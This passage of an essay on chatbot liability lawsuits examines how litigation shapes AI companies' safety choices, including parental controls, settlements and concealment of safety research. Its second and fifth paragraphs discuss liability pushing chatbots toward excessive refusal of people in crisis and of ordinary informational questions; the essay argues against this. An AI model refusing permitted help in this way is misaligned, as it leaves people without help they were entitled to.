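Companies have made several changes soon after being sued. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines filed their case. Character Technologies, facing a growing number of lawsuits, stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Fortune reports that in August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. OpenAI said it had already been working on parental controls, so timing alone can't show how much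 the lawsuit contributed. But lawsuits at least give managers a reason to spend money protecting users who are too few to affect user growth.

Liability can also encourage the wrong safeguards. Suppose that talking thoughtfully with a group of people in crisis would save five who would die if the chatbot refused, but would contribute to the deaths of two others who would otherwise live. A lawyer could show a jury the transcripts from the two deaths, but nobody could identify the five people who died because the chatbot refused. A company that wants to minimise lawsuits would therefore make its chatbot refuse, and three more people would die.

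Not all of the lawsuits give companies a reason to make chatbots refuse to talk. Habib complains that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor called the emergency services, while other families say it should have guided someone towards help. A jury deciding whether a reasonable company would have designed the chatbot differently can consider the benefits of conversation, provided it hears evidence about people the chatbot helped. OpenAI could collect that evidence by following up with users who consent.

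The danger of excessive refusal is greatest where the chatbot gives ordinary information. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave the gunman neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill. A company liable for every such answer would have to refuse many innocent questions. But the widow's claim concerns the whole pattern of questions, and judging whole conversations would give companies very different incentives from judging single answers.

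Concealment is harder to prevent, because a company's safety research can be used against it in court. Researchers can use OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, but so can a lawyer trying to prove that the company knew about the problem. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against measuring it again. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees alleged that company lawyers had blocked or altered research on children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied. Marketing lawsuits also give companies a reason to promise less about safety, because a state can challenge those promises as false.

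Disclosure rules can penalise a company for withholding evidence, as the EU's presumption of a defect does, but a company can still avoid collecting the evidence. Regulators could close that gap by requiring every large chatbot company to measure the same few harms in the same way. A company would then not look worse than its competitors just because it had measured harms and they had not.
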